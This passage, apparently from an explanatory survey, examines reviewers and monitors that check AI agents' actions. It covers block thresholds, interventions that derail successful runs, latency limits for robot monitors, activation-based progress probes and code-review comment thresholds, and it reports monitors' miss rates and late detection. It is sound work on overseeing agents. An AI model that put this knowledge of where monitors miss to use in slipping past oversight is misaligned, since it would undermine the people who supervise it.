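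To set the threshold *θ*, engineers run the check in shadow mode, where it records scores but blocks nothing. They assume that every step of a successful run was correct, decide what share of successful runs they are willing to interrupt, and choose the lowest *θ* that stays within that limit. Suh and colleagues treat a false block as worse than a miss, as long as separate safeguards cover irreversible steps such as payments. After a block, the system can hand the task to a general agent, repair the program or ask a person. If the model answers neither "yes" nor "no", the system lets the step proceed.

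The researchers measured misses by starting correct programs from unexpected states, which produced 24 steps that the check should have blocked.

| Reviewer | Correct runs interrupted | Bad steps allowed | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | At most 8.4% | 17 of 24 (71%) | 1.5 s |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4% to 25.0% | 6 of 24 (25%) | 1.6 s |

The first column counts whole runs. Each program has about six checked steps, so interrupting 8.4% of runs corresponds to falsely blocking roughly 1.4% of steps.

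Suh and colleagues don't compare task success with and without the check, so the check's overall effect is unknown. They measured the reliability gains they report by comparing the reusable programs with ordinary agents.

### Interventions that make agents fail

That comparison matters because an intervention can ruin a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether an agent would fail. When the predicted probability passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The model gave a higher probability of failure to a step from a failing run than to one from a successful run 94% of the time.

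The effect on the success rate is

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

where *p* is the share of tasks the agent fails alone, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. The intervention helps only if *p* > *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*).

The researchers tried four versions of the intervention. The table shows the best one for each agent on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and ALFWorld, a simulated household.

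| Agent | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, with intervention | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

On HotPotQA, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when an agent that already had the right answer often abandoned it. Qwen's agent succeeded on 51% of the questions when the trained model chose when to interrupt it, and on 49% when the interruptions were equally frequent but random. Even perfect predictions would have added only 4 to 8 points to the agents' success rates, while picking the better of two finished runs would have added 7 to 11. More detailed feedback worked better than the standard warning for Qwen's agent but worse for MiniMax's.

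A small pilot can show in advance whether intervening is likely to help. In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, intervening rescued about 12% of the Qwen agent's failing runs (*r*) and broke about 56% of its successful ones (*d*). The agent failed 89% of the time, which is above the break-even rate of 0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%, so the pilot correctly predicted a gain. But the agent succeeded so rarely that the estimate of *d* came from very few runs.

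These interventions aimed to prevent failed tasks, not damage. A reviewer that makes an agent finish slightly fewer tasks may still be worthwhile if it prevents the loss of a database.

### When the reviewer is slower than the controller

Review delays every action it covers, including the harmless ones. In the opening example, a reviewer that took one second per action would add 167 minutes over 10,000 actions, about four times as long as the 40 one-minute retries. The time spent per dangerous action stopped would then rise from five minutes to 25. That delay is acceptable for an agent working overnight, but a moving robot often can't wait even a second.

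The robot arm in *VLA-Corrector* (2026) takes 100 milliseconds per action. Its monitor takes less than 28 milliseconds in 95% of cases and runs while the arm is moving, so the arm waits 0.008 milliseconds on average. HDH, the small reviewer trained on a robot's own runs, is also fast enough, adding 37 milliseconds per decision. A large language model that takes a second or more is too slow to be used this way and has to be used differently.

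It can judge a plan instead of each action. If a plan covers *n* actions lasting *T* each, and the policy needs time *t* to compute the next plan while the current one runs, the reviewer has

*nT* − *t*

to judge it. With eight actions of 100 milliseconds and a policy that needs 232 milliseconds, as the one in *VLA-Corrector* does, 568 milliseconds remain. A longer plan gives the reviewer more time, but the robot then acts on an older view of the scene.

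The reviewer can also run alongside the policy and stop it if something goes wrong. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) puts the limit for large vision-language models at about one check per second and warns that the time spent on diagnosis may itself lead to a collision. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels half a metre between checks, so this arrangement is better suited to failures that develop slowly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) suggests querying the model less often when watching for stalled progress, so that the scene has time to change between checks.

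Finally, the system can call the model only rarely. Shi's traffic controller calls it only when two signal phases score almost the same, and auto mode uses slow reasoning only for the few actions its quick first stage flags. Fewer slow calls lower the average delay, but a moving machine still needs something safe to do during the longest delay.

### Reading progress from inside the policy

A much cheaper monitor can use calculations that the policy has already done. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a simple linear formula to estimate, from the internal activations of the robot policy π0.5, what fraction of a task remains. They needed only successful runs, which they labelled by time, so that the value falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. During a new run, the monitor calculates

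*s* = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − *t* ÷ *μ*)

where *t* is the time elapsed and *μ* the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average and the probe estimates after 10 seconds that 80% of the task remains, *s* is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when *s* passes a threshold.

The researchers used 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, to compare it with Robometer, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that also estimates progress.

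| Monitor | Failures caught at 5% false alarms | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 64% | 0.026 ms |
| Robometer | 33% | 550 ms |
| Robometer, trained further on successes and failures from these tasks | 72% | 550 ms |

The probe is fast, but it doesn't give early warning of most failures. On average, it detected a failure 60% of the way through the run, and it had caught only 19% of failures by the halfway point. Detection that late can save time on a stalled run but may not prevent a spill.

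On a real robot arm, the probe distinguished failed moments from successful ones slightly better overall than the further-trained Robometer. The probe did worse than chance on the task of pouring coffee beans, perhaps because spilled beans take up so little of the image. But a version of the probe that hadn't trained on that task did well on it. Each task had only 20 runs, so neither result is reliable.

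False alarms are a smaller problem for robots that fail often. If half of all runs fail, 93% of alarms from a monitor with the probe's simulated error rates are correct. If the policy improves until one run in 20 fails, only 40% of the alarms are correct.

### Fewer comments from a code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that reviews finished code by commenting on proposed changes. The team chose to miss somewhat more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy. For example, a reviewer that finds 90% of faults would catch only 45% if half of developers used it, while one that finds 70% would catch 63% if 90% of developers used it.

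They want each comment to be worth more than it costs:

*PS* − *V* − (1 − *P*)*A* > 0

Here *P* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* the cost it saves if it is, *V* the cost of having a person check it, and *A* the further damage from a false alarm. The reviewer should therefore comment only if

*P* > (*V* + *A*) ÷ (*S* + *A*)

Unlike the blocking rule, this one counts the time someone spends reading correct comments. If *V* and *A* are both five minutes, a fault that would waste an hour is worth reporting when *P* is above 15%, but one that would waste six minutes is worth reporting only when *P* is above 91%.

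Developers can adjust the tradeoff between catching faults and avoiding false alarms through written instructions, which can range from reporting only the most certain and critical faults to reporting as many as possible. Better information can improve both. GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run code. Extra reasoning time mostly reduced false alarms, since even a short review found many of the serious faults that people had already confirmed.

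Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. This is evidence that the comments are useful, but it doesn't measure their accuracy, because an author may ignore a real fault or make a needless change. When OpenAI uses automatic checks to train its coding models, it accepts more false alarms, presumably because no developer has to read them.

### What to measure before deploying a reviewer

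A trial in shadow mode can supply many of the numbers a deployer needs without blocking anyone's work. The main ones are:

- **The base rate and the cost of each kind of harm.** Finding nothing dangerous in 3,000 actions is still compatible with a rate of 10 in 10,000. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) calculates the share of correct alerts at a base rate chosen to match real use, which is more informative than the share in a test set full of attacks.
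- **The miss rate for each kind of harm.** In the opening example, only about one allowed action in 5,900 is a miss, so checking allowed actions at random would find very few. Replaying past incidents and inserting dangerous actions into recorded sessions is quicker, though less representative.
- **False blocks per action and per session.** At 0.4% per action, a session with 100 reviewed actions has a 33% chance of at least one false block if they are independent. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a team that found a denial, right or wrong, in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. If a reviewer applies many rules, the deployer should count harmless actions that trigger any of them, as Beno does. With 23 independent rules that each have a 1% false-alarm rate, 21% of harmless actions would trigger at least one.
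- **The slowest reviews and the share with no usable answer.** A median of 1.5 seconds reveals little about the delay that matters to a moving machine.
- **Results with and without the reviewer on the same tasks.** This requires real blocks, because shadow mode can't show how the agent reacts to them. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks.

A pilot of that size can show that a reviewer ruins a quarter of an agent's runs, but it is far too small to measure how many rare disasters the reviewer prevents. The deployer has to estimate that number from the base rate of disasters and the reviewer's miss rate.
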